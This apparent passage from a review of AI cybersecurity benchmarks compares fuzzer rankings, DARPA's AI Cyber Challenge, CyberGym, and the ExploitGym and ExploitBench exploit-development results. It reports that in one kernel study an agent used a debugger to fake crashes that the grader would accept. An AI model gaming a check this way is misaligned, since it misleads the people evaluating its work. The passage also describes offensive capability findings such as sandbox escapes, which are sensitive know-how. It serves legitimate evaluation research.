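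The researchers also increased the number of runs per program from 20 to 60, but agreement barely improved, so chance variation between runs couldn't explain most of the mismatch. In *In Bugs We Trust?* (2026), Madadi, Lee and colleagues, including Böhme, examined whether the choice of programs explained the mismatch. They split the programs at random into two halves, ranked the fuzzers by bugs found on each half, and measured how well the rankings agreed, averaging the results over many splits. Agreement was weak on the programs from the 2022 study (below 0.4 on their scale) and moderate on Magma (between 0.4 and 0.7). When they ranked the fuzzers by coverage on both halves, agreement was strong.

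On the 2022 programs, coverage on one half was a better predictor than bug counts of how the tools ranked by bugs found on the other half. On Magma, coverage and bug counts predicted that ranking equally well. Bugs are so scarce that a few lucky finds can reorder the tools, while every program has thousands of branches to count.

Among these experiments, the split-half test comes closest to measuring transfer, because it checks whether finding bugs in some programs predicts finding them in others. Its weak result makes low agreement between a benchmark and real discoveries harder to interpret, because the two may require different skills or there may be too few discoveries to rank the tools reliably. Larger tests are more reliable, and by the standard correction that Madadi and colleagues cite, an agreement of 0.30 between two halves corresponds to about 0.46 for a full-size test.

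### DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a contest from 2023 to 2025 in which the same programs contained both planted and real bugs. Seven finalist teams combined fuzzers with language models to build systems that had to find and patch flaws in open-source C and Java projects without human help. In *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026) analysed the final using the organisers' database. Contest organisers and a member of the winning team helped write the paper.

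The organisers wrote most of the planted flaws by hand, modelling them on old vulnerabilities. The flaws were new so that the language models couldn't have had the answers in their training data. The "planted" total also includes a few real bugs, found during preparation or in unreported OSS-Fuzz results.

At the semifinal in August 2024, the systems found 22 planted flaws and one real bug, in the database engine SQLite3 (DARPA, 2024). At the final a year later, they found 54 of 63 planted flaws and 18 real ones, six in C and 12 in Java, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 distinct real bugs, ten in C and 15 in Java. The share of planted flaws found rose from 37% to 86% between the two rounds, and the number of real bugs found also rose. But the contest had grown from five code repositories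 to 28, according to the award presentation, Carney's *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, so the systems had many more places to find real bugs.

The real bugs differed in kind from the planted ones. Some of the planted Java bugs let an attacker run commands or reach files outside a permitted folder. Most of the real Java bugs only made a program run out of memory or stack space. Only two of the 25 real bugs are listed as buffer overflows.

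The 25 real bugs also turned up mostly in challenges that had planted flaws. The organisers included several challenges with no planted flaw, solely for finding real bugs, but these produced only two. The systems may have done worse without a planted flaw to find, or those programs may have had fewer bugs that the systems could find.

To judge how hard the planted flaws were, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on them three times. They ran it only on the entry points that led to a flaw, with 16 processor cores for each and up to six hours. It triggered 34 of the 63 flaws: 30 of the 40 in C but only four of the 23 in Java. The teams' systems found 22 that the fuzzer missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this mostly to the language models, which could work out file formats and encodings that random changes rarely get right. In 15 of those 22 cases, though, the challenge was to check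 a recent change to the code, so the systems knew which lines were new and much of the search was already done.

### Did the best teams find the most real bugs?

Carney's presentation shows which teams found the most real bugs overall and in Java. The table lists these results next to the discovery points and spending that Zhang and colleagues report.

| Team, in order of final place | Discovery points, C | Discovery points, Java | Spending | Real bugs |
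|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 52.6 | 27.0 | $103,300 | Most overall |
| Trail of Bits | 31.0 | 21.3 | $39,600 | At least one |
| Theori | 22.7 | 31.6 | $31,800 | Most in Java |
| All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain | 22.6 | 29.7 | $75,400 | At least one |
| Shellphish | 31.4 | 16.5 | $57,800 | At least one |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 49.1 | 21.1 | $39,800 | At least one |
| Lacrosse | 1.5 | 0.0 | $7,800 | At least one |

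Team Atlanta earned the most discovery points and found the most real bugs. Theori led on both measures in Java. These results suggest that teams that are better at finding planted flaws are also better at finding real ones, though each comparison covers only the top team.

Lacrosse's results suggest that real bugs didn't earn discovery points. The system triggered a planted flaw and also found a real bug, but its score includes only one accepted proof of concept. If real bugs had earned points, the match would mean little, because the same finds would count in both measures.

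Breakdowns are a bigger problem. Team Atlanta's system failed on every challenge based on poi, a Java library that contained seven of the planted flaws and four of the real bugs. That one failure could have given Theori the lead in both columns. Spending doesn't explain Theori's result, since only Lacrosse spent less. Some systems stopped partway through the contest, but that explains little of Team Atlanta's lead in real bugs, because 24 of the 25 were in challenges from the second of seven phases, when most systems were still running. But the scored final took place only once, and Klees and colleagues showed how little one can conclude from a single run.

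The final placings are a worse guide to discovery than the discovery points, because patches earned up to three times as many points as proofs of concept. 42-b3yond-6ug came second on discovery but sixth overall after a fault in its patch submission system. The rank correlation between the final placings and the discovery points is 0.61.

### Searchers that can read the code

The lessons about repeated runs and rankings apply to AI agents as much as to fuzzers, since agents' results also vary from run to run. A high correlation across many models can also hide disagreement about which are best. Suppose six models have the same order on a benchmark and at discovery, except that the benchmark's top three come third, first and second at discovery. The rank correlation is 0.83 across all six models but −0.5 among the top three, so the benchmark would mislead someone choosing among those three.

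The findings about coverage depend more on how fuzzers work. An agent can notice bugs by reading code, and a measure of how much code it ran would leave those out. Measuring how much code it read wouldn't show whether it had understood the code.

Planted bugs also test a language model differently from a fuzzer, because a bug that is hard for a fuzzer to trigger can be conspicuous in the source code. LAVA's secret value is nearly impossible to guess, but in the code it appears in an odd comparison with an arbitrary number. Zhang and colleagues mention three planted flaws in the DARPA final that were backdoors labelled with the word "flag", a convention from hacking competitions. Two of these were among the 22 flaws that the teams' systems found and the fuzzer missed.

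Reusing real bugs, as Magma does, was a clear improvement over planting artificial ones for testing fuzzers, but it risks contamination when the test is for language models. DARPA's organisers avoided that risk by writing new flaws. FIXREVERTER's method may be a compromise, because undoing a fix can leave a realistic bug where no public report describes one.

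## Experiments that vary what the agent is told

Researchers can measure how much a description of a bug helps an agent by testing it on the same bug twice, once with the description and once without. The program and the agent stay the same, so any difference between the scores comes from the description or from chance. Comparing planted bugs with real ones can't isolate the effect of not knowing where to look, because the bugs themselves also differ.

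Many papers call the version without a description the "zero-day setting", which is misleading. *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 14 bugs that all had public CVE entries, and withheld the descriptions. The agents had to search, but for bugs that somebody had already found and that the researchers had exploited by hand before including them. Someone who searches the current version of a program doesn't know whether it contains a bug that anyone can find.

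### CyberGym's four levels

The largest experiment of this kind uses CyberGym's 1,507 bugs. An agent passes if its input crashes only the unpatched version of the program. Wang and colleagues defined four levels, each giving the agent all the information from the previous level plus more.

| Level | What the agent gets | Situation it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The source code of the vulnerable version | A search with no lead |
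| 1 | Also a written description of the bug | Work from a public report |
| 2 | Also a crash trace, which lists the functions that were running when a known input crashed the program | Work from a report that gives the exact location |
| 3 | Also the patch and the repaired source code | An attack on users who haven't installed the fix |

Level 1 is the main test. The agent can run its inputs on a compiled copy of the program, read the output and try again. The median description is 24 words, while the median project has 1,117 files and about 387,000 lines of code. The median patch changes seven lines in one file, so even a short description can save much searching.

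In one example, the description named the faulty function and said that a certain block of an image file had to be shorter than five bytes. The agent searched the code for the function's name and found a sample image of the right type in the project's tests. It built a test file that had no effect, then added one byte, which caused the crash. The description had given the agent the bug's location and most of what it needed to trigger the crash.

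Wang and colleagues ran all four levels with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in a general-purpose scaffold, the software that supplies a model's tools and instructions. GPT-4.1 reproduced 141 of the 1,507 bugs at level 1, or 9.4%, based on the sum of the figures in their contamination check. At level 0, without the description, it reproduced 3.5%, or about 53 bugs. The description made success 2.7 times as likely, and the crash trace and the patch raised the success rate much further.

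Of the 142 bugs that became public after GPT-4.1's training data ended, the model reproduced eight with the description and five without, a ratio of 1.6. This is lower than the ratio for the full set, but the two would have been the same if the model had reproduced two fewer bugs without the description, so the newer bugs don't show that the true ratio is lower.

### What the ratio measures

The ratio of 3.5 to 9.4, or 37%, does not measure the share of bugs GPT-4.1 can locate by itself, because the description reveals more than the location and some bugs are harder than others.

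The image example shows the first problem. A description that gives the triggering condition makes the bug easier to trigger as well as to locate. Some of the drop from 9.4% to 3.5% therefore comes from losing that help, and the effect of not knowing the location could be smaller than the ratio between those figures.

Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. Suppose a benchmark has 100 bugs, and each description reveals only the bug's location. Ten of the bugs are easy: the agent locates each of them 40% of the time and, once it has, triggers it 80% of the time. It locates each of the other 90 bugs 5% of the time and then triggers it 1% of the time. On average, the agent reproduces 8.9 bugs with descriptions and 3.2 without, so the ratio is 2.7, the same as GPT-4.1's. The agent locates 8.5% of the bugs on average, but dividing 3.2 by 8.9 gives an estimate of 36%. The hard bugs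 barely affect the ratio because the agent rarely triggers them even when it knows where they are.

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, did best on bugs whose known crashing input was shorter than ten bytes. About two-thirds of the bugs in the benchmark have inputs longer than 100 bytes, and the models reproduced only around 10% of those.

The ratio can also change as models improve. If the hypothetical agent learned to trigger every bug it located but got no better at locating them, it would score 100% with descriptions and 8.5% without, and the ratio would rise from 2.7 to almost 12. A ratio measured on GPT-4.1 therefore can't be used to estimate how a much stronger model would do without descriptions.

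CyberGym's grading makes level 0 look harder than an open search in one respect, because the agent can look for any bug but passes only if it triggers the one that the patch fixed. But the test version is certain to contain at least one bug that a fuzzer could reach. The 3.5% is the rate at which GPT-4.1 rediscovered particular fuzzer-found bugs, and its rate of finding any bug in a current program could be higher or lower.

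### Newer scores are for level 1

In Wang and colleagues' own tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the best score on the full benchmark, 17.9%. On a random sample of 300 bugs, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 7.7% with minimal reasoning and 22.0% with high reasoning. Changing this setting made about as much difference to GPT-5 as the description had made to GPT-4.1.

Scores are now much higher. Anthropic has reported that, with one attempt at each bug on the benchmark Wang and colleagues built, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65%, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 67% and Claude Mythos Preview scored 83%. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, a report on an OpenAI announcement, gives 85.6% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 81.8% for GPT-5.5.

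Anthropic's models had a description of each bug, and so do agents on the public leaderboard run by Wang and colleagues, which ranks them at level 1. High scores in this setting leave little room for improvement at triggering described bugs, but a model that scores 83% with descriptions might score 70% or 10% without them.

Small differences between the leading models' scores probably mean little even at level 1. In *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1*, the security company depthfirst describes failures caused by faults in the test itself, such as descriptions that don't match the patch. It argues that the gap between scores of 90% and 95% may come from tuning an agent to the benchmark, and recommends moving on to tests that include finding unknown vulnerabilities.

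Anthropic has an internal test that comes closer to this. According to *It was in the system card*, a blog post about the safety document for Claude Opus 5, the test uses fully patched programs from OSS-Fuzz and gives no hints about particular targets. The model has to find a vulnerability and develop it partway into an exploit. Opus 5 achieved the top score on four targets and Mythos 5 on 13. These counts can't be compared with CyberGym percentages, because the top score requires exploitation as well as discovery, but they do show that two strong models can differ by a factor of three on a test without hints.

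### Early experiments on web applications

The best-known figures on withheld descriptions come from much weaker models. *LLM Agents can Autonomously Exploit One-day Vulnerabilities* (Fang, Bindu and colleagues, 2024) tested ten models on 15 disclosed bugs, most of them in web applications. The agent was 91 lines of code and had a web browser, a terminal and web search. With the CVE description, GPT-4 exploited 13 of the bugs (87%) in at least one of five attempts, and the other nine models exploited none. Without the description, GPT-4 exploited one (7%).

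Fang and colleagues also found that, without the description, GPT-4 identified the correct flaw for five of the 15 bugs but exploited only one of those five. This could be because the description helps a great deal even after the agent has found the flaw, but the number of attempts may explain much of the gap. An agent that identifies a flaw in only one of its five attempts has just one chance to exploit it. Even with descriptions, GPT-4 succeeded in only 40% of single attempts, and at that rate it would exploit about two of the five.

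GPT-4 took about as many steps without the description (21.3 on average) as with it (24.3), although searching for a flaw might be expected to take longer than attacking a known one. Fang and colleagues suspect that the model's limited working memory cut the search short, and they suggest that separate planning and helper agents could improve the results.

Zhu and colleagues put this suggestion into practice later in 2024 with a team of agents. A planning agent explores a website and decides what to try, a manager picks specialists, and each specialist looks for one type of flaw using a few reference documents. With GPT-4 and no descriptions of the bugs, the team exploited 42% of the 14 bugs in at least one of five attempts, and 18% of its individual attempts succeeded. Its five-attempt score was twice that of Fang and colleagues' single agent without descriptions, and its success rate per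 attempt was 4.3 times as high. Without the planning structure, the specialists' success rate per attempt fell by a factor of 13.

So how much worse a given model performs without a description depends on how the scaffold organises the search. The specialists also act as a hint, because at least nine of the 14 bugs were of the three common types for which the team had a dedicated specialist. This makes the test easier than searching for a kind of flaw that nobody planned for.

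Wang and colleagues found that the choice of scaffold matters even when agents are given descriptions of the bugs. Four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 had similar success rates but solved different sets of bugs. Together they solved 18.4%, nearly twice the best single result.

### When any bug counts

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) used a different grading rule. An agent passes if it achieves any of eight goals, such as reading protected files or logging in as the administrator, using any flaw. The benchmark contains 40 critical vulnerabilities in web applications, all disclosed in May and June 2024. Three agents running GPT-4o tried each task five times, with and without the CVE description.

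In the paper's results and conclusion, the best scores are 25% with the description and 13% without, or about ten bugs versus five. The introduction instead gives 13% as the best score with descriptions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

One of the agents, AutoGPT, did better without descriptions. Zhu and colleagues read its logs and found that, without a description, it sometimes came across an easier flaw than the one described. In a payroll program, for example, the CVE entry described a flaw in one page, but AutoGPT got in through another flaw in the login form. Under CyberGym's rule, this would have been a failure. Where any bug counts, a description can lower an agent's score by directing it to a hard one.

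CVE-Bench's rule is closer to what an attacker cares about but less useful for measuring discovery. The grader records only that the agent broke in, so someone would have to check separately whether the flaw it used was new.

The table shows how much the ratio varies across these experiments. The last three rows count success in any of five attempts. The figures for the single agent on 14 bugs are approximate because Zhu and colleagues' text gives them only as multiples of the team's score.

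| Experiment | With description | Without | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1, all bugs | 9.4% | 3.5% | 2.7 |
| CyberGym, GPT-4.1, 142 newer bugs | 5.6% | 3.5% | 1.6 |
| Fang and colleagues, GPT-4, 15 bugs | 87% | 7% | 13 |
| The same single agent, GPT-4, 14 bugs | about 75% | about 21% | 3.6 |
| CVE-Bench, best of three agents, 40 bugs | 25% | 13% | 2 |

Chance could explain much of the difference between the third and fourth rows. Removing the descriptions cut the same agent design's score by a factor of 13 on one small set of bugs and 3.6 on another, but the lower scores represent only one bug in the first set and about three in the second. The often-quoted drop from 87% to 7% is good evidence that GPT-4 depended heavily on descriptions in that experiment, but with so few bugs it is poor evidence of the size of the effect.

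Allowing more attempts also shrinks the ratio. If an agent succeeds in 40% of attempts with a description and 4% without, the ratio is 10 for a single attempt. After five independent attempts, the chances of at least one success are 92% and 18%, a ratio of about 5. Papers that allow different numbers of attempts can therefore report different ratios for the same agent.

In all five rows, agents did better with descriptions, but these results don't show whether skill at exploiting known vulnerabilities transfers to finding new ones. Testing that would require running many models both with and without descriptions and checking whether they rank in the same order. Most of these experiments tested only one capable model without descriptions. CVE-Bench tested three agents, but all ran the same model, so the differences between them reflect their scaffolds.

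Researchers can also score detection and exploitation separately instead of comparing two versions of one task. BountyBench, which Wang and colleagues list as covering 40 real-world bugs in 31 projects, has separate tasks for each. This measures detection directly, so researchers don't have to infer it from a drop in the exploitation score.

### Giving the model the right piece of code

Some tests reveal a flaw's location without describing the flaw, by giving the model only the code that contains it. In April 2026 such a test started a public argument about Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had restricted access to the model, saying the model had found thousands of zero-days, including bugs in two operating systems, a 17-year-old one in FreeBSD and a 27-year-old one in OpenBSD.

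In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Fort reported that much cheaper models could recognise the same bugs. Fort is the founder and chief scientist of AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing vulnerabilities. He gave eight models the faulty FreeBSD function and asked them to assess its security. Like the caption code, this function copies data into a fixed-size space without checking that it fits. All eight models identified the flaw, including one that costs $0.11 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text).

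The OpenBSD bug, which depends on how the code compares very large numbers, was much harder. Of the eight models that Fort tested on it, one worked out the whole flaw in a single answer and another worked out most of it. The rest missed important parts, and one of them called the code "robust".

Fort said that these experiments did not test whether models could find bugs in a whole codebase. He concluded that cheap models can do much of the analysis once a good system has narrowed the search, and that the system matters more than the model. His company sells such a system and so has an interest in this conclusion, though it may still be right.

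A reader then pointed out that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function. Fort ran six models three times on each version. The models flagged the vulnerable version in all 18 runs and wrongly flagged the repaired one in 12 of 18. Only one model was right every time. A program that answered "vulnerable" to everything would have scored 100% on the original test.

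False alarms matter far more in a search than in a test on one function. Suppose one function in 1,000 is faulty, and a model flags every faulty function and two-thirds of the sound ones. Someone would have to check about 667 reports to find the one real bug. The false-alarm rate is probably lower for ordinary code than for repaired functions, which still handle risky data, but even a 5% rate would produce about 50 false reports for each real one.

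Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tested how much the choice of code had helped. Semgrep, which also sells code-scanning tools, gave five models either the whole file or only the faulty function, and ran each test eight times. The table shows how often the three leading commercial models (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) named the faulty function as their main finding. For OpenBSD, the answer also had to include at least one part of the correct explanation.

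| Bug | Whole file | Faulty function only |
|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 2 of 24 runs | 24 of 24 runs |
| OpenBSD | 0 of 24 runs | 16 of 24 runs |

The table leaves out the two open models because Semgrep's text and tables give different results for one of them. Semgrep's scoring was strict. In seven of eight runs on the whole FreeBSD file, Opus 4.6 got to the faulty function after reporting something else, so someone who read the complete answer would have learned about the bug.

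Semgrep says AISLE's prompts explained exactly how the flaw worked. Fort says he gave the models a smaller hint, telling them that the function handled login data from the network and that the length came from the incoming message. Even this helps considerably, because the bug is a missing length check.

In *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, a third company, Vidoc Security, had the model itself split each file into sections during a planning step, then had a separate agent examine each section. The FreeBSD file had 42 sections, and the faulty function was in the 30th. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 both found the bug in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD bug in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither model fully identified the flaws in two other programs, FFmpeg and wolfSSL.

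These results suggest that the models failed on whole files mainly because they spread their attention over too much code, and that a simple scaffold can fix this. Scanning one file cost less than $30. However, Vidoc Security chose the files because Mythos had already found bugs in them, and it did not report how many false alarms the other sections produced.

Fort's follow-up, *System Over Model*, described a scanner that avoids having to choose a file by having a cheap model examine every file in turn. The scanner then checks its findings in several rounds. Fort first tested it on the FreeBSD file with six models, which detected the known bug in 13 of 18 runs and wrongly reported it in the repaired file in 1 of 18. The extra checking seems to have removed most of the false alarms about this bug, though the test didn't count false alarms about anything else in the file.

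A commenter on *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a forum post about the dispute, objects that the follow-up repeated only the easier FreeBSD result, not the OpenBSD one. Fort also replayed 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had found in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The scanner detected only a handful reliably, and some of the 15 were not detected by any model.

Fort argues that choosing the file made no difference, because the scanner treats every file separately and would have given the same answer in a scan of the whole system. This is true of the model's answer, but in a full scan somebody still has to pick it out from all the others. When Fort ran the scanner on about 35,000 files of FreeBSD's core code, hundreds of findings survived the automatic checks. His team sorted them by confidence and closely reviewed the top 30 to 40, some of which turned out to be real bugs.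 Fort doesn't say where the known FreeBSD bug would have ranked. If it had ranked below about 40th, the team would have missed it even though the model had recognised it.

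## Benchmarks of exploit development

Most of the tests described so far end once an agent has named a flaw or crashed a program. Two benchmarks from May 2026, ExploitGym and ExploitBench, test whether an agent can go on to build a working exploit for a bug that the researchers supply. AI companies now quote results from both when they announce new models. This section starts with a study of the Linux kernel that stops at the crash.

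### From a patch to a crash

The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system, so a bug there can compromise the whole machine. *Patch-to-PoC* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent the patches for 100 kernel bugs from a Google programme that rewards working exploits. The agent could read the source code, run the unpatched kernel and inspect it with a debugger, but had no internet access. To pass, it had to crash the kernel. The researchers checked by hand that the stronger model's crashes came from the intended bugs, and they counted four cases as failures because an agent had used the debugger to fake a crash.

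OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max reproduced 56 of the 100 bugs with one attempt at each, taking 19 minutes and $4 per bug on average. GPT-5.1 Codex, on a lower reasoning setting, reproduced 47.

A second run with the stronger model reproduced 52 bugs, of which 45 were also among the first 56. Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from two overlapping lists, gives 56 × 52 / 45, or about 65 bugs that the model could reproduce. Pu and colleagues then kept rerunning the bugs that had failed both times and reproduced only one more, for a total of 64. The closeness of this total to the estimate suggests that the model could either reproduce a bug fairly reliably or not at all, so more attempts would have reproduced few of the other 36.

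The stronger model could usually reach the right code but had more trouble creating the conditions in which it misbehaved. In 29 of its 44 failed attempts, the model used the debugger to pause the kernel at chosen points, and in all 29 the kernel reached at least one of them. It reproduced only seven of 24 race conditions (bugs that appear when two operations overlap in time), compared with 49 of the other 76 bugs.

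Many of these bugs have public write-ups that the model could have memorised. It reproduced 59% of the bugs fixed before its training data ended and 52% of those fixed afterwards, a difference that chance could easily produce. Memorisation therefore doesn't explain most of the score, but only 42 of the bugs were fixed after the training data ended, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

### Why a crash is not an exploit

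Any failure can cause a crash, but an exploit has to make the program go wrong in the way the attacker chose, and reliably enough to work on someone else's machine. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in the Anthropic article *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept shows only that someone can reach or reproduce a bug, not that an attacker could do harm with it.

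Whether a bug visibly crashes a program doesn't reliably show whether an attacker can use it. One ExploitGym task concerns V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs a web page's JavaScript. The task starts from a five-line script that crashed a debugging version of V8 but produced only a harmless error message in the release version. GPT-5.4 still developed it into an exploit that ran code without permission, although the exploit stopped working once the researchers turned the standard defences back on.

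### ExploitGym

Wang and colleagues give the agent the source code, the compiled program, a description of the bug and an input that triggers it, but withhold the patch. The agent has to read a secret that it can reach only by running code without permission. Of the 898 bugs, 520 are in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. In the main test, each model had one attempt of up to two hours at each bug, with mitigations off. OpenAI and Anthropic allowed the researchers to run their models without the usual safety filters.

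| Model | Ordinary programs (520) | V8 (185) | Linux kernel (193) | All (898) | Still successful with mitigations on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 107 | 38 | 12 | 157 | 45 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71 | 27 | 22 | 120 | 21 |
| GPT-5.4 | 38 | 15 | 1 | 54 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 15 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10 | 2 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| GLM-5.1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

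Mythos Preview exploited 17% of the bugs, but nobody knows the highest possible score. Some bugs may be impossible to exploit, and many have no known exploit to prove otherwise. Across all the experiments, including some longer runs, the models together exploited 239 different bugs, so at least that many are exploitable with mitigations off.

Low scores don't always mean low ability. GPT-5.4 refused 36 tasks on safety grounds, and Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a bug was unexploitable. High scores can also overstate what an ordinary customer could do with the model. When the researchers restored OpenAI's default filters and used the standard instructions, the filters blocked every attempt by GPT-5.5, usually before it had used any tools.

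Mythos Preview succeeded on 21% of both the V8 bugs and the bugs in ordinary programs, and GPT-5.5 did slightly better on V8 (15%) than on ordinary programs (14%). Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder, and it looks that way in the raw counts because the benchmark contains fewer V8 bugs. The kernel was harder for both models. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 kernel bugs and Mythos Preview on 12, so the models' ranking depends on the kind of software even when they are given the bug.

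A benchmark's scores also depend partly on how its bugs were originally found. Within V8, agents did better on bugs people had reported than on those Google's fuzzers had found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report bugs with clear consequences, whereas many fuzzer crashes are shallow.

ExploitGym also shows that a crash-based score can be a poor guide to how well a model exploits bugs. On CyberGym, which only requires triggering a crash, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. ExploitGym's ordinary programs come largely from the same collection. On those programs, Mythos Preview exploited nearly nine times as many bugs as Opus 4.6. Both benchmarks rank Mythos Preview higher, but the gap on CyberGym gave little indication of how large the gap on ExploitGym would be.

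#### Mitigations and time limits

For the last column of the table, the researchers reran each model's successful tasks with standard mitigations on. Mythos Preview succeeded again on 29% of the tasks it had solved, GPT-5.5 on 18% and GPT-5.4 on 6%. Mythos Preview therefore solved 15 times as many tasks as GPT-5.4 with the mitigations on, up from about three times as many with them off.

Chance probably accounts for some of the fall. An agent that can exploit a bug in half its attempts will fail half its reruns even if the task has not changed. Repeating the same tasks with mitigations off would have shown how large this effect was. Agents also got no second try at tasks they had failed the first time, so the figures in that column are better read as minimums.

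Wang and colleagues raised the time limit to six hours per bug for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 had roughly 15 successes within the first half hour and made almost no progress after that. Mythos Preview was still adding exploits well after two hours, with no clear levelling off. A short test would have understated the difference between the two models.

#### Checking which bug the agent used

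An agent can obtain the secret through a different bug from the one it was assigned, so a second AI agent reads the record of each successful run and counts it only if the first agent used the assigned bug. Two of the researchers tested two such judges by independently labelling a sample of successful runs. They dropped one unclear case, leaving 58 runs, 30 of which had used the intended bug. The judge running GPT-5.5 agreed with the researchers on all 58. The judge running Claude Opus 4.6 agreed on 56 and wrongly accepted two exploits that had used an unrelated bug.

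For most models, Wang and colleagues used both judges and had people review disagreements. But Anthropic ran the tests of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and only the Claude judge assessed those. This has little effect on the result. The judge rejected 69 of Mythos Preview's 226 captured secrets, leaving 157 successes. If it wrongly accepted two in every 28 exploits of unrelated bugs, about five of those successes would be errors. At three times that rate, about 19 would be errors, and Mythos Preview would still be ahead of GPT-5.5.

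The instructions are another small source of doubt. Wang and colleagues say that Mythos Preview received an extra file of instructions, while Cheng and colleagues say that all the models had the same prompts.

### ExploitBench

A pass-or-fail result doesn't show where an unsuccessful agent got stuck, so *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) divides exploitation into 16 capabilities, grouped into five tiers from 5 (lowest) to 1 (highest). It tests agents on 41 known V8 bugs. For each one, the agent receives a short description and the patch, but no input that triggers the bug.

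V8 runs with the same defences as in the released browser, including a sandbox that isolates the memory holding a page's JavaScript objects so that a bug there can't easily affect anything else. Each attempt lasts up to 300 turns, each consisting of one round of reasoning and one tool use.

The table shows the number of bugs on which a model demonstrated at least one capability in each tier, in any of three attempts.

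| Tier | What the agent achieved | Capabilities | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Opus 4.7 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ran the code that the patch changed | 2 | 41 | 41 | 40 | 41 | 40 |
| 4 | Triggered the bug, for example with a crash | 3 | 37 | 27 | 23 | 24 | 5 |
| 3 | Controlled some memory inside the sandbox | 4 | 35 | 13 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| 2 | Read or changed memory outside the sandbox, or learned its layout | 5 | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
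| 1 | Took control of what the program runs | 2 | 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos Preview ran code of its own choosing on all 18 bugs counted for it in tier 1. GPT-5.5 redirected the program on one bug but did not run its own code. According to Cheng and colleagues, success at this level in a browser is roughly equivalent to taking over one tab, so an attacker would have to do more to take over the whole computer.

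The eight publicly available models that Lee and Brumley tested each triggered between five and 27 of the 41 bugs. Only four triggered more than half, so the results are more mixed than Lee and Brumley suggest when they call triggering a crash "routine" for these models. Three models never controlled memory inside the sandbox, and a fourth did so on only three bugs. The other four did so on 10 to 16 bugs, but only GPT-5.5 escaped the sandbox in the main test, on two bugs.

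At tier 4, Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 37 bugs to 27. The difference was much larger above tier 4, where Mythos Preview ran its own code on 18 bugs and GPT-5.5 on none, but a test limited to tier 4 would not have shown it.

The tiers aren't always consecutive steps. In one successful run, Mythos Preview controlled memory inside the sandbox before it produced a crash. Some bugs in V8's compiler, which translates JavaScript into machine instructions, rarely cause a crash when triggered, because they make the compiler produce the wrong instructions instead. A benchmark that accepts only crashes would fail an agent that understood such a bug but didn't produce a crash.

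#### Grading without a judge

Lee and Brumley use fixed checks instead of an AI judge. For example, to test whether an exploit can read memory, the grading program hides a random number in memory and checks whether the exploit returns it. The program repeats the test three times with memory rearranged, and the exploit has to pass every time. In the main test, 429 submissions relied on fixed memory addresses and earned no credit for them. Rearranging memory prevents a model from passing by copying an exploit that contains someone else's addresses, though the model can still benefit from training data about similar bugs.

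One of Mythos Preview's exploits is harder to attribute to memory. The publicly known exploits for that bug worked only some of the time, but Mythos Preview wrote one that was almost fully reliable. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit had privately discussed the plan Mythos Preview used and rejected it as too complex.

#### Reminders and scaffolds

The main test uses the same simple scaffold for every model, so that differences in score come from the models. Lee and Brumley also ran a version that sends automatic reminders, for example when an agent tries to stop early. With reminders, GPT-5.5 controlled memory inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro's count fell from 16 to eight, partly because more of its runs ended in connection failures. With OpenAI's own coding tool, GPT-5.5's count rose to 20 at about a fifth of the cost, and the model used one bug to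 run its own code.

Lee and Brumley conclude that the public models failed because they lacked the necessary reasoning, not because they ran out of turns, since failed attempts didn't cluster at the 300-turn limit. Their results for code execution support this, because neither reminders nor a different scaffold brought any public model close to 18 bugs. The evidence from the middle tiers is less clear. If a few reminders can raise a score by two-thirds, the score without reminders partly measures persistence.

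Mythos Preview achieved code execution on 18 bugs without reminders and 16 with them. The two versions together covered 21 bugs, with twice as many attempts as either alone. The reminders came from software, although The Decoder reported the 21 as a result achieved with occasional human hints.

### Why the two benchmarks' scores don't compare

Mythos Preview scored much higher on V8 bugs in ExploitBench than in ExploitGym. It ran its own code on 44% of ExploitBench's bugs with defences on. In ExploitGym, it succeeded on 21% of the V8 bugs with mitigations off and 9% with them on.

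| | ExploitGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent receives | Description and triggering input | Description and patch |
| Defences in the main test | Off | On |
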